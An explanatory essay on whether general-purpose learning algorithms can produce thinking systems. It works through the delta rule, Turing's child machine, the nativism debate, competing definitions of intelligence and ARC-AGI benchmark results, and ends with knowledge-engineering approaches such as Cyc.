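# Learning Algorithms and Intelligence: Can General-Purpose Learning Alone Produce a System That Thinks?

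## What separates a learning algorithm from the intelligence it produces?

A learning algorithm, or learning rule, is a fixed procedure that changes a system's internal state in response to experience. Intelligence is something the system itself may have before, during or after the procedure runs. People often use "the AI" to mean either the method by which engineers train a system or the trained system that answers questions. The difference matters for an old question that computers have made practical, which is whether one general learning procedure, given a rich enough environment and enough time, would produce a system that thinks. The alternative is that intelligence consists of knowledge, or of symbols and rules for handling them, that evolution or a programmer has to put in first.

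The working definition of "thinking" here is forming and combining internal representations to reach conclusions or plans that the input does not supply. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, found the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a conversational test.

Any case of learning involves a learning rule, an initial state, experience and a learned system. The learning rule is the procedure that produces the learned system from the initial state and the experience. The initial state is everything the learner has before experience: its architecture (the fixed layout that determines what it can represent and compute), its starting values, its goals and any built-in knowledge. The experience is whatever the learner encounters after that. We can easily credit the rule with something that came from the initial state or the experience,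 and a very small example makes it possible to separate what each contributed.

### A learner with one adjustable number

Take a learner that predicts a number y from a number x by the formula y = wx. The weight w is the only thing in it that can change. After each example the learner compares its prediction with the right answer and updates the weight:

w ← w + 0.1(y − wx)x

The rule multiplies the error by the input and adds a tenth of the result to w. The learner starts with w = 0 and trains repeatedly on one fact, that one mile is 1.609 kilometres (x = 1, y = 1.609). The first prediction is 0, so the error is 1.609 and w moves to 0.161. The next error is 1.448, and w moves to 0.306. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after n updates w = 1.609(1 − 0.9ⁿ). The learner then starts again from w = 0 with inches and centimetres (x = 1, y = 2.54).

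| Updates | w, shown miles and kilometres | w, shown inches and centimetres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.161 | 0.254 |
| 2 | 0.306 | 0.483 |
| 10 | 1.048 | 1.654 |
| 44 | 1.593 | 2.515 |

After 44 updates, both weights are within one per cent of their correct values, 1.609 and 2.54. Neither number was in the update rule or the initial state, which was zero both times, so both came from the experience.

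This learner can never convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, however many examples it gets, because the conversion is y = 1.8x + 32 and its architecture has no constant term. At 0°C it predicts 0 whatever the weight w is, but the right answer is 32. That example doesn't change the weight, because the update multiplies the error by x, which is 0. A weight of 5 correctly converts 10°C to 50°F, but it converts 20°C to 100°F instead of 68°F. The problem can be fixed by changing the architecture to include a second adjustable number b, so that the learner predicts y = wx + b. The same rule can update b by treating it as a weight on an input that is always 1. Repeated examples at −1, 0, 1 and 2 degrees will then bring w to 1.8 and b to 32.

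The learning rule can also fail because of the examples it is given. Each update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1x², where x is the length of the journey in miles. This factor is 0.9 for one-mile journeys, so the error shrinks, but −1.5 for five-mile journeys. A learner that sees only five-mile journeys therefore overshoots by more each time and never settles, even though they contain the same information about how miles convert to kilometres.

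Engineers call this formula the delta rule. In 1988, the psychologist Robert Rescorla remarked that it is "virtually identical" to the Rescorla–Wagner model, an influential theory of how animals learn that a bell predicts food (quoted in Rothschild, 2026, *The New Associationism*). The delta rule is also the simplest case of gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Gradient descent scores a system's errors with a loss function, works out which small change to each adjustable number would reduce the loss fastest, makes that change and repeats. If the loss is ½(y − wx)², its slope with respect to w is −(y − wx)x, and changing w by one tenth of the slope in the opposite direction gives the rule above.

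The same parts are all visible in a real language model if it is small enough. In his February 2026 blog post *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy presents one that trains and runs in 200 lines of Python. Its experience is a file of about 32,000 first names. Its architecture is a miniature transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, and its starting values are 4,192 random numbers. The rule is a refined form of gradient descent. For each name, the model assigns probabilities to each next character, and the algorithm measures how far off they were (the loss) and adjusts every number slightly. Over 1,000 updates, each using one name, the loss falls from about 3.3, the result of blind guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37. The model then produces names like "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

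Karpathy writes, "The parameters are the knowledge of the model", and those parameters began as random numbers. Nobody wrote code specifying which letters go together in a name. But the architecture also limits what the model can learn. It handles at most 16 characters at a time, so it can't learn a regularity that spans more than that, just as the learner with one weight couldn't learn the 32 in the Fahrenheit formula.

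A learned system can work differently from the rule that produced it. The one-weight rule, for example, subtracts and adjusts to produce a system that multiplies. Rothschild makes this point about large language models while defending a modest associationism, the view that learning proceeds by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. Training a language model is slow, gradual and driven by error, much like conditioning, but when the trained model works through a problem step by step, the process looks far more like reasoning. The fact that a system learned by association therefore doesn't show that it can only associate. Determining whether the step-by-step work really is reasoning requires examining the trained model, because the training rule doesn't settle the question.

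### Turing's child machine

Turing drew much the same division in 1950, when he considered how to program a computer to pass for a person in written conversation. He estimated that this would take no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, by his own reckoning, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket" (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 billion digits). He thought a quicker method was desirable.

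Turing observed that an adult mind is shaped by its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that nobody would call education. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that simulates an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

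Turing's plan to program a child's mind and then teach it saves work only if the child's brain is mostly blank, like a new notebook. He hoped this was true but had no evidence for it. If a newborn's brain contains a great deal of mechanism, most of the programming he thought would take sixty workers still has to be done. He also did not expect to get the child program right the first time. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this process with evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He hoped it would go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will help.

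In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing defined "unorganised machines", roughly networks of simple units with no designed plan, and suggested that a human infant's cortex is one. He discussed educating simple machines of this kind with rewards and punishments, and continued one machine's education until its organisation resembled that of the ACE, the computer he had designed for the laboratory. In 1950 he reported experiments in which he had taught a child machine a few things, but he considered the teaching method "too unorthodox" to count them a success.

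Turing recognized that reward and punishment are severely limited as a way of teaching. If the teacher has no other way to communicate with the pupil, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. So Turing also wanted "unemotional" channels, through which a teacher could give orders in a symbolic language.

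Turing also considered giving the child machine a complete system of logical inference from the start, adding in a footnote that this system "will not have to be learnt". The machine would store propositions with labels such as "conjecture" or "well-established fact", and would carry out any command that became well-established. If it held "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true", it would infer the command to do its homework and start. Even this machine would have plenty to learn, because logic permits a huge number of next steps at every point without determining which is worth taking. Turing thought guidance on that could come partly from authority and partly from the machine's own inductions. He did not choose between a simple child machine and one with built-in logic, writing only that "opinions may vary".

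A computer's rules determine how it will react whatever happens to it, so how can a learning machine change its rules? Turing answered that the rules that change are more modest ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. He didn't explain the parallel, but presumably he meant that statutes are passed and repealed while the Constitution mostly stays the same. In the one-weight learner, the update formula is like the Constitution, and "multiply by 0.306" is like a statute that lasts for a single step.

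He also concluded that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. *Formal Raising* (2026), a paper on building ethical properties into AI systems, treats this as an early statement of a central difficulty with deep learning, which is that engineers can guide a network's development from outside but only partly understand its internal representations.

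In a 1951 talk quoted in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), Turing warned that a teacher could easily arrange a machine's experiences to build it into a form the teacher had intended all along. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as having a man inside the machine. By this standard for learning, training the one-weight learner is cheating, since whoever decided to show it 1.609 a few dozen times fixed the outcome in advance. Most real training is harder to classify because the trainers choose the examples without knowing what structure will result.

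### A general rule does not imply a blank learner

A rule is domain-general if it works in the same way on every subject matter. Gradient descent has a strong claim to be one. As Rothschild stresses, engineers use it for vision, language and game play, and the cleverness lies mostly in recasting each problem so that there is a graded error to reduce. A learner with a domain-general rule need not start out empty, though people often picture it that way. In the one-weight example, if w starts at 1.6, the learner converts miles to kilometres almost perfectly before it has seen any data. It has something very like innate knowledge of miles, but its learning rule is unchanged, so training it on inches and centimetres will still move w to 2.54.

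Designers of convolutional networks, which are commonly used to recognise images, build in a constraint that makes the network process every small patch of a picture in the same way. Gradient descent then fits the network to the data within that constraint. The constraint gives the network an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. How much inductive bias a learner needs is partly a mathematical question. Rothschild concludes that a learning mechanism common to all domains is compatible with biases specific to each, and that the success of the common mechanism in AI does not undermine the evidence from developmental psychology for special biases about number, agency and space.

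The philosophical dispute about how minds begin is therefore mainly about the initial state. Nativists think minds start with substantial domain-specific knowledge or machinery, while empiricists think knowledge and concepts come from experience, through mostly domain-general learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* presents together the classic images of the two views, from the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. John Locke described the mind as a blank slate, and Gottfried Leibniz replied that it is more like a block of marble whose veins already mark out the figure of Hercules.

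Neither empiricists nor nativists believe the mind starts as a completely blank slate. Margolis and Laurence point out in *In Defense of Nativism* (2013) that something has to explain why people learn about the world and rocks do not, and both camps take that something to be innate. The paper quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine, who said that even the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". On the paper's account, the camps disagree about which psychological systems are not acquired by any psychological process and serve as the basis for acquiring everything else in the mind. Empiricists think these systems are few and general, so if an adult has a special system for some subject, general learning must have built it. Nativists think they also include many systems dedicated to particular subjects. The two views are ends of a continuum, and a person can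 be nearer one end about language and nearer the other about chess.

On this account, nativists accept that people learn. A nativist about faces, for example, holds that people learn each new face with machinery made for faces. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) likewise describes the Language Acquisition Device, the linguist Noam Chomsky's proposed faculty for learning grammar, as an innate learning mechanism. In the four-part division, a nativist may posit extra content in the initial state, extra learning rules, or both.

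Many writers, including Laurence and Margolis (2024) in *The Building Blocks of Thought*, use "rationalism" for what others call "nativism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two, using "nativism" for views about the initial conditions of mental life and "rationalism" for views about the character of what we can know. Its entry *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* reports that philosophers still disagree about whether "innate" has any satisfactory general definition. Here, "innate" means part of the initial state, or developing from it without being learned.

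### Three ways to claim that learning is enough

"General-purpose learning is enough" can mean any of the following.

- It is enough in principle. Some domain-general rule, with suitable experience and no limit on time or computing power, would turn a nearly empty initial state into a system that thinks.
- It is enough in practice. People can do this with data, machines and time that they could actually obtain.
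- It is how human minds arise. Children get from birth to adult thought mainly by domain-general learning.

Building a thinking system through general-purpose learning alone would show that it is possible in principle, and so would finding that children learn this way. But possibility in principle wouldn't show that engineers can build such a system or that children learn this way. For example, a proof that some learning rule would eventually produce a thinking system is of little use to an engineer if the process would take longer than the age of the universe.

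The practical claim and the claim about children are also independent. Engineers might succeed with a nearly blank learner and vastly more data than any human encounters, even if children are born with a great deal built in. Or children might start nearly blank and use a learning rule that no engineer has found. Marcus assumes that humans are born with significant innate machinery and asks separately whether artificial systems should have it too. Much of the literature is less careful. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) describes the usual pattern, in which an author classifies language models as empiricist or rationalist and then concludes that the matching view of the mind is correct in general.

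Buckner argues in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* that the achievements of deep learning support a moderate empiricism about cognition. Rothschild makes a weaker claim, which seems safer, that machines that learn to converse and play chess by adjusting numbers have badly damaged an argument for nativism that goes back to Plato. The argument holds that nativism must be true because no workable account of learning could explain what people come to know. The machines' success doesn't establish how much a human infant starts with, which is a question for experiments on infants.

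## Is intelligence the ability to learn or what has been learned?

Whether a newborn baby is more intelligent than a conventional chess program depends on whether "intelligence" refers to what a system can do now or to how well it acquires new abilities. The program can beat any human player but will never learn to do anything else, while the baby can do very little but can learn an enormous amount. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) finds both meanings in the early years of the field. Marvin Minsky defined AI in 1968 as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them, so a machine that performs the tasks has succeeded, however it acquired the skill. John McCarthy, according to a later paraphrase, wanted machines to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Psychologists make a similar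 distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to handle new problems.

If intelligence is skill, a newborn has hardly any, a chess program has a lot in one game, and a large language model has a lot in many areas, even if its weights never change again. If intelligence is the ability to learn, the newborn is far ahead of the chess program. The language model is harder to judge by this definition, because it can pick up a new rule during a conversation but loses it when the conversation ends.

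Chollet thinks the chess program misled people because humans have to learn chess. A person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it, but that inference fails for a program whose engineers wrote the strategy themselves. Researchers have long complained of an "AI effect", in which, as soon as a machine can do a task, critics decide that the task never needed thought. Chollet replies that the complaint confuses the process of intelligence, which the engineers used to write the program, with its product, the program itself.

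### Legg and Hutter's measure

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 published definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also gave it a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, a complete rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is anything a computer program could simulate that returns an observation and a reward after each action, as a game does. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. Υ (upsilon) is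 the agent's overall score.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that earns the full reward in the 20-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores about a tenth as much as an agent that earns 1% of the reward in the 10-bit one. No general method exists for computing K, so the formula defines intelligence but can't be run as a test. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score, though scores also depend on the programming language used to measure K.

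Because π covers everything an agent would ever do, a newborn's score includes the rewards it would earn after years of experience, so its ability to learn counts. The chess program earns reward in chess and very little elsewhere. The formula contains histories and actions but no weights. If the language model answers differently after seeing some examples, it is responding to its history, and that counts toward its score whether or not its weights have changed.

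### Chollet's definition, and two systems that reach 90%

Chollet objects to measuring skill alone because an engineer can "buy" as much of it as they like, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. He defines intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring skill. For each task, the core of his formula is

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

averaged over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are whatever the initial state already contains that helps with the task. Experience is the relevant information that the system receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is higher the further the task departs from what the training covered. Chollet expresses all three in terms of the lengths of programs, as Legg and Hutter do with environments.

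Suppose two systems learn to answer yes-or-no questions in an unfamiliar subject. System A reaches 90% accuracy after 20 examples and system B after 20,000. Someone who cares only about the final skill would rate them equally.

On Legg and Hutter's measure, learning quickly matters because a slow learner loses reward while it learns. In an environment that lasts for 100,000 questions, with equal reward for each right answer, A would earn 0.8999 of the possible reward and B would earn 0.82. This assumes that both systems get 50% right by guessing until they reach 90%. If the environment lasted a thousand times longer, B would also earn 0.8999.

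On Chollet's definition the difference is much larger. If neither system had useful priors and every example carried the same amount of relevant information, A was a thousand times as efficient as B.

Suppose that A's designers had written the rule for this subject into it, and A used the 20 examples only to recognise which of its stored rules applied. Its accuracy is the same, so A and B still tie on skill. Its reward in this environment is also the same, so Legg and Hutter's measure still puts A ahead here. A system that learned the rule from 20 examples would beat A on their measure overall, but only by earning more reward in other environments where the stored rule is no help. Of the three definitions, only Chollet's counts the built-in rule against A on this task. How much it counts depends on how one converts a built-in rule into examples. If the rule is worth the 19,980 examples it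 saved, A's total is 20,000, the same as B's, and A loses its advantage.

Chollet's measure could give a mediocre score to a system that did what no human had managed, if the system learned inefficiently. Chollet holds that no single skill demonstrates intelligence unless it is a skill at learning across a broad range of tasks. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Nobody could have built in the proof or put it in the training data. Chollet's formula can credit the proof as an extreme case of generalisation difficulty, but it must also divide by an enormous quantity of training text. A mediocre score seems acceptable from a measure of efficiency, but less so if the measure is meant to capture everything people mean by intelligence.

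### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus to go with the definition, and it has grown into a series called ARC-AGI. The test is meant to hold priors roughly equal by using only basic notions that almost everyone has, such as objects and counting. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one easy task, every area enclosed by a green outline turns yellow. Each task has a different rule, so memorising old answers is little use.

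ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that ARC Prize launched in March (ARC Prize, 2026). The player receives a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and a set of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang et al., *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the player needs on each level with the number that people needed when they first saw it.

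The first major result in the table comes from Chollet's announcement, quoted by Willison (2024). The December 2025 figures come from ARC Prize, the September 2026 figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the 4 December 2026 results from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost, where reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec 2024 | OpenAI o3 | 75.7% | within a $10,000 limit |
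| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec 2024 | OpenAI o3, 172 times the computing | 87.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 a task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec 2025 | Poetiq, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 a task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | 91.25% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | $26,098 in all |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's setup | 99.9% | $18,817 in all |
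| ARC-AGI-3 | Dec 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | 81.2% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Dec 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider's setup | 100% | – |

Progress on ARC-AGI was slow and then very fast. On the first version, the best language models rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, but o3 reached 75.7% later that year. On ARC-AGI-3, frontier models scored 0.26% at launch. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even when it won. Six months after launch, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

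In Chollet's terms, this is direct evidence of efficient use of experience, at least within a game. It doesn't settle how much to discount the result for prior knowledge. The games draw on simple concepts, but a language model starts with everything it learned from its training data, and o3 had also trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argued in January that AI reasoning still depended on how well a model's knowledge covered the subject.

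Small models that start from random weights begin with less prior knowledge. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one for an hour and a half on ARC puzzles alone, with the test answers hidden. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. By December 2026, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. A purely symbolic program by Case and Danger, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33% on the test's public puzzles. A learner can evidently make some progress with a thousand or so puzzles. Larger systems' prior knowledge may account for much of the gap between these scores and the top ones, though those systems also use far more computing power.

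ARC Prize does not call Astra's result artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in ARC Prize's benchmark have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to learn. ARC Prize plans a fourth version of the benchmark, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

### The eager student and the finished mind

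The same choice between skill and learning affects what AI companies think they are building. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the term AGI arose as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could do nothing else. The term therefore came to suggest a machine that can do everything. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, reinforced that picture because more of it made models better at almost everything. By this standard, he said, a human being is not an AGI, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead.

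Sutskever described superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old, "a great student, very eager", who doesn't know much yet and could become a programmer or a doctor. Patel contrasted this with the older idea of a finished mind that already knows how to do every job in the economy, and Sutskever agreed that he meant a mind that can learn to do every job. Releasing such a system would start a period of trial and error in the world.

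The student and the finished mind differ most on the day of release. Patel pointed out that copies of the student could learn different jobs at the same time and then pool what they had learned, which humans can't do. The student would then have become the finished mind, a single model that can do every job. Until then, a company would have to judge the student largely by how it learns, because it would not yet have many of its eventual skills.

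### Learning while the weights stay fixed

Today's language models already learn something after release. If a user types "dax 3 is 7, dax 5 is 11, dax 10 is 21" and asks for dax 8, a good model infers that "dax" means doubling a number and adding one, and answers 17. Its weights do not change. A language model computes each new piece of text from everything in its context, the text it can currently take in, so the three examples change the intermediate values it uses to calculate the answer. Researchers call this in-context learning. In a new conversation without the examples, the model cannot tell what "dax" means.

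In-context learning fits the definition of a learning algorithm, so gradient descent has produced a system that contains another way of learning. The trained weights are the procedure, the intermediate values are the state, and the three examples are the experience.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward), doesn't think this is enough. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build systems that never stop learning. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton objects that after a language model is released, "the weights never change", so it stops building new concepts in them as it did during training. Javed adds that new context changes the model's state, but the model learned how to respond to such states during training. On this view, the dax answer uses an ability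 the model already had.

They think this matters because of what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, so every mind relies on rough approximations and has to keep adjusting them to whatever part of the world it is in. Some of those adjustments are major. Javed mentions people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are, and at first can't walk. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

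The podcast's hosts replied that a sensible division of labour already exists, with common skills in the weights and personal details in the context. They also pointed out that some products' weights do change, as when the software company Cursor updates its code-completion model using data from its users. Javed accepted this as continual learning but called it inefficient, because the company pools data from thousands of people and nobody can teach their own copy something specific.

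Updating a model after each conversation leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the network had already learned. The one-weight learner is the clearest case, since training it on inches erases what it learned about miles. A large network has room for both facts, but a careless update still changes weights that other knowledge depends on. Sutton and Javed propose giving every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change with each new example. They would also keep adding units with random weights that the network can use to learn new concepts. They believe this will cure forgetting, but Javed says it requires training a new model from scratch, and they have yet to show it working at the scale of today's language models.

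Another reply to Sutton is that fixed weights limit a model less than they seem to. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose to 38.3% when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense it when it grew long. The Decoder reported that Chollet considered such general-purpose settings fair. Zeng and colleagues raised the same model's score on those games from 13.33% to 95.35% with software that had it write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and plan with it. The people who designed that procedure deserve some of the credit. But OpenAI's settings contained no advice about the games, and letting the model keep what it had already worked out was enough to make a large difference.

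Learning from practice over many hours is closer to what Sutton has in mind, and until recently the evidence supported him. The research group Epoch AI has models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex and fairly obscure board game, while taking notes. Its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found in July that frontier models did not improve over 30 playthroughs. In October the group reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved perfect scores in over half its attempts, but by exploiting one overpowered card, which the group then banned. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench* has since found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten playthroughs. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which uses a set of other long tasks, estimated in July that the speed at which agents learn within a task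 was doubling about every three months.

A model that keeps notes can retain what it learns after a conversation ends. But the notes can hold only what the model can put into words, and they help only if the model can use them later with the same fixed weights. A person can read a good manual on riding a bicycle many times and still be unable to ride one. Nobody has yet established how much expertise a language model likewise can't gain from notes.

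### What is left of the dispute

Part of this disagreement is about words. "Competence" can mean what a system can do now, and "learning efficiency" how much competence it gains from a given amount of experience and a given initial state. In these terms, the newborn has little competence but high learning efficiency, while the chess program is competent at one game and does not learn. The language model has broad competence and learns well within its context, but this learning does not change its weights. Minsky, Chollet and Sutton could accept all of these descriptions and still disagree about which quality to call intelligence.

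Neither quality is the same as thinking. The one-weight learner learns but doesn't think. A system with fixed weights might be able to think even though it learns nothing lasting, much as people who can no longer form new memories can still reason about what is in front of them.

Agreeing on the words would leave two questions open. The first is whether a model with fixed weights, a large enough context and good notes can acquire every skill that changing the weights could provide. Sutton and Javed predict that it can't, and longer versions of the board-game experiment could test their prediction. The second is where learning efficiency comes from. The trained model needed three examples to understand "dax", but the same architecture with random weights would learn nothing from them. The trained model acquired its ability to learn from a few examples through a much slower learning process,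 which needed an enormous amount of text.

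## Can intelligence be built by writing knowledge in?

From the late 1950s to the 1980s, one of the leading plans in AI was to write down what a mind needs to know and put it directly into a machine, instead of waiting for the machine to learn it slowly. Advocates of this plan also wanted machines to learn, but they thought a machine that knew almost nothing would never learn much.

### Being told comes before learning

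In *Programs with Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1959) wrote that his ultimate objective was to make programs that "learn from their experience as effectively as humans do". He thought the learning programs of the day were far from this goal. Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved partly by adjusting the weights it gave to features of a position, much as the one-weight learner adjusts w. McCarthy doubted that this method could ever discover an abstract principle of the game, because a machine can only discover an abstraction if it has a fairly simple way to represent it.

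McCarthy also considered machines that could represent any behaviour, such as "nerve nets", and would learn by trying behaviours out. Almost all of these behaviours are useless, so the search would take too long. A change that is simple to describe in words may also need many scattered changes to the net. He compared this to mutating a blueprint, which usually gives you a wart or parts that don't fit together. Language expresses abstractions simply, so he concluded that for a program to learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it".

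Gradient descent later avoided much of the search problem by calculating which way to move each weight instead of trying behaviours at random. That wasn't an obvious option for large networks in 1959, when McCarthy proposed the "advice taker", a program that would store sentences in formal logic and deduce what follows from them. In his example, the program is given the goal of getting a traveller to the airport. It holds the facts that the traveller is at a desk at home, that the car is also at home, and that home and the airport are in the same county, along with general rules about where one can walk and drive. From these it deduces that the traveller should walk to the car and then drive. Anyone could improve the program's behaviour by telling it something new, without knowing how it worked.

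In the discussion printed with McCarthy's paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the few it needed. The airport example avoids this difficulty because McCarthy had already picked the relevant facts.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon turned this way of building programs into a general claim about minds. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are arrangements of symbols. The machine also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the system can carry out. Ordinary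 computers very nearly fit this definition.

Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to be intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which guides research although many diseases have other causes. They accepted that their hypothesis might be false.

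The hypothesis's claim of necessity is bolder than its claim of sufficiency. A computer can simulate a neural network, so an intelligent network running on a computer would be consistent with sufficiency. But it would cast doubt on necessity if nobody could find anything in the network's workings that behaved like symbols and expressions. The hypothesis also leaves open how the expressions get into the system. A programmer could type them in, or the system could learn them from experience.

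### Why Lenat put knowledge before learning

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who had built some of the best-known programs of the 1970s, made the case for typing knowledge in. In their 1987 paper *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, expanded in 1991, they argued that a program performs well mainly because of the specific things it knows, and that clever general methods of reasoning contribute much less.

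Their best evidence was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and colleagues began in the 1960s to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the limits of three-dimensional space leave 42,867,912 possible structures. Adding the rules of chemical valence cuts the number to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb about mass spectrometry reduce it to 1,284,792, and some basic chemistry to 1,074,648. Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance measurements then leave a single structure. Getting these rules from chemists was easier than building a computer 43 million times as fast, which could have searched the original list in the same time.

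Programs of this kind, called expert systems, often needed only 50 to 1,000 if-then rules to become competent at a narrow job. Outside that job they failed absurdly. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program diagnosing measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. In an unfamiliar situation, a person falls back on more general knowledge or draws an analogy with something far removed. A program would have to know a great deal about everything to do either.

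Lenat had already tried to build programs that could learn on their own. His program AM started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It made hundreds of surprising discoveries, but then they tapered off. *Cyc*, Liu's long history of Lenat's work, reports that adding new rules by hand led to more discoveries, but only for a while. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also look for new rules of thumb, but it eventually stalled too. Lenat blamed the small stock of knowledge that both programs started with, and compared them to a campfire too far from the trees to start a forest fire.

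Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, argued that a system must already know a good deal to learn more. He compared the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with the same sentence using "advocated" instead of "feared". To learn anything about the police from either one, a reader has to work out who "they" are, which requires already knowing something about police and demonstrators. Lenat wrote that learning happens "at the fringe of what one already knows", so a system that knows little learns little, and its stock of knowledge stays small. His solution was to write in enough knowledge by hand for learning to take over.

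### Cyc

Lenat began writing knowledge into a system in 1984, with a project called Cyc. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and recorded what the writer assumed readers already knew. If the writer explained that coke is used up in turning ore into metal, they would add that both coke and ore must be worth less than the metal, and then the general rule that commercial products are worth more than what goes into them.

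One of the assertions in Lenat's article is that you have to be awake to eat. In a simplified version of Cyc's notation, it looks something like this:

```
(implies
  (and (isa ?e Eating)
       (performedBy ?e ?x))
  (awakeDuring ?x ?e))
```

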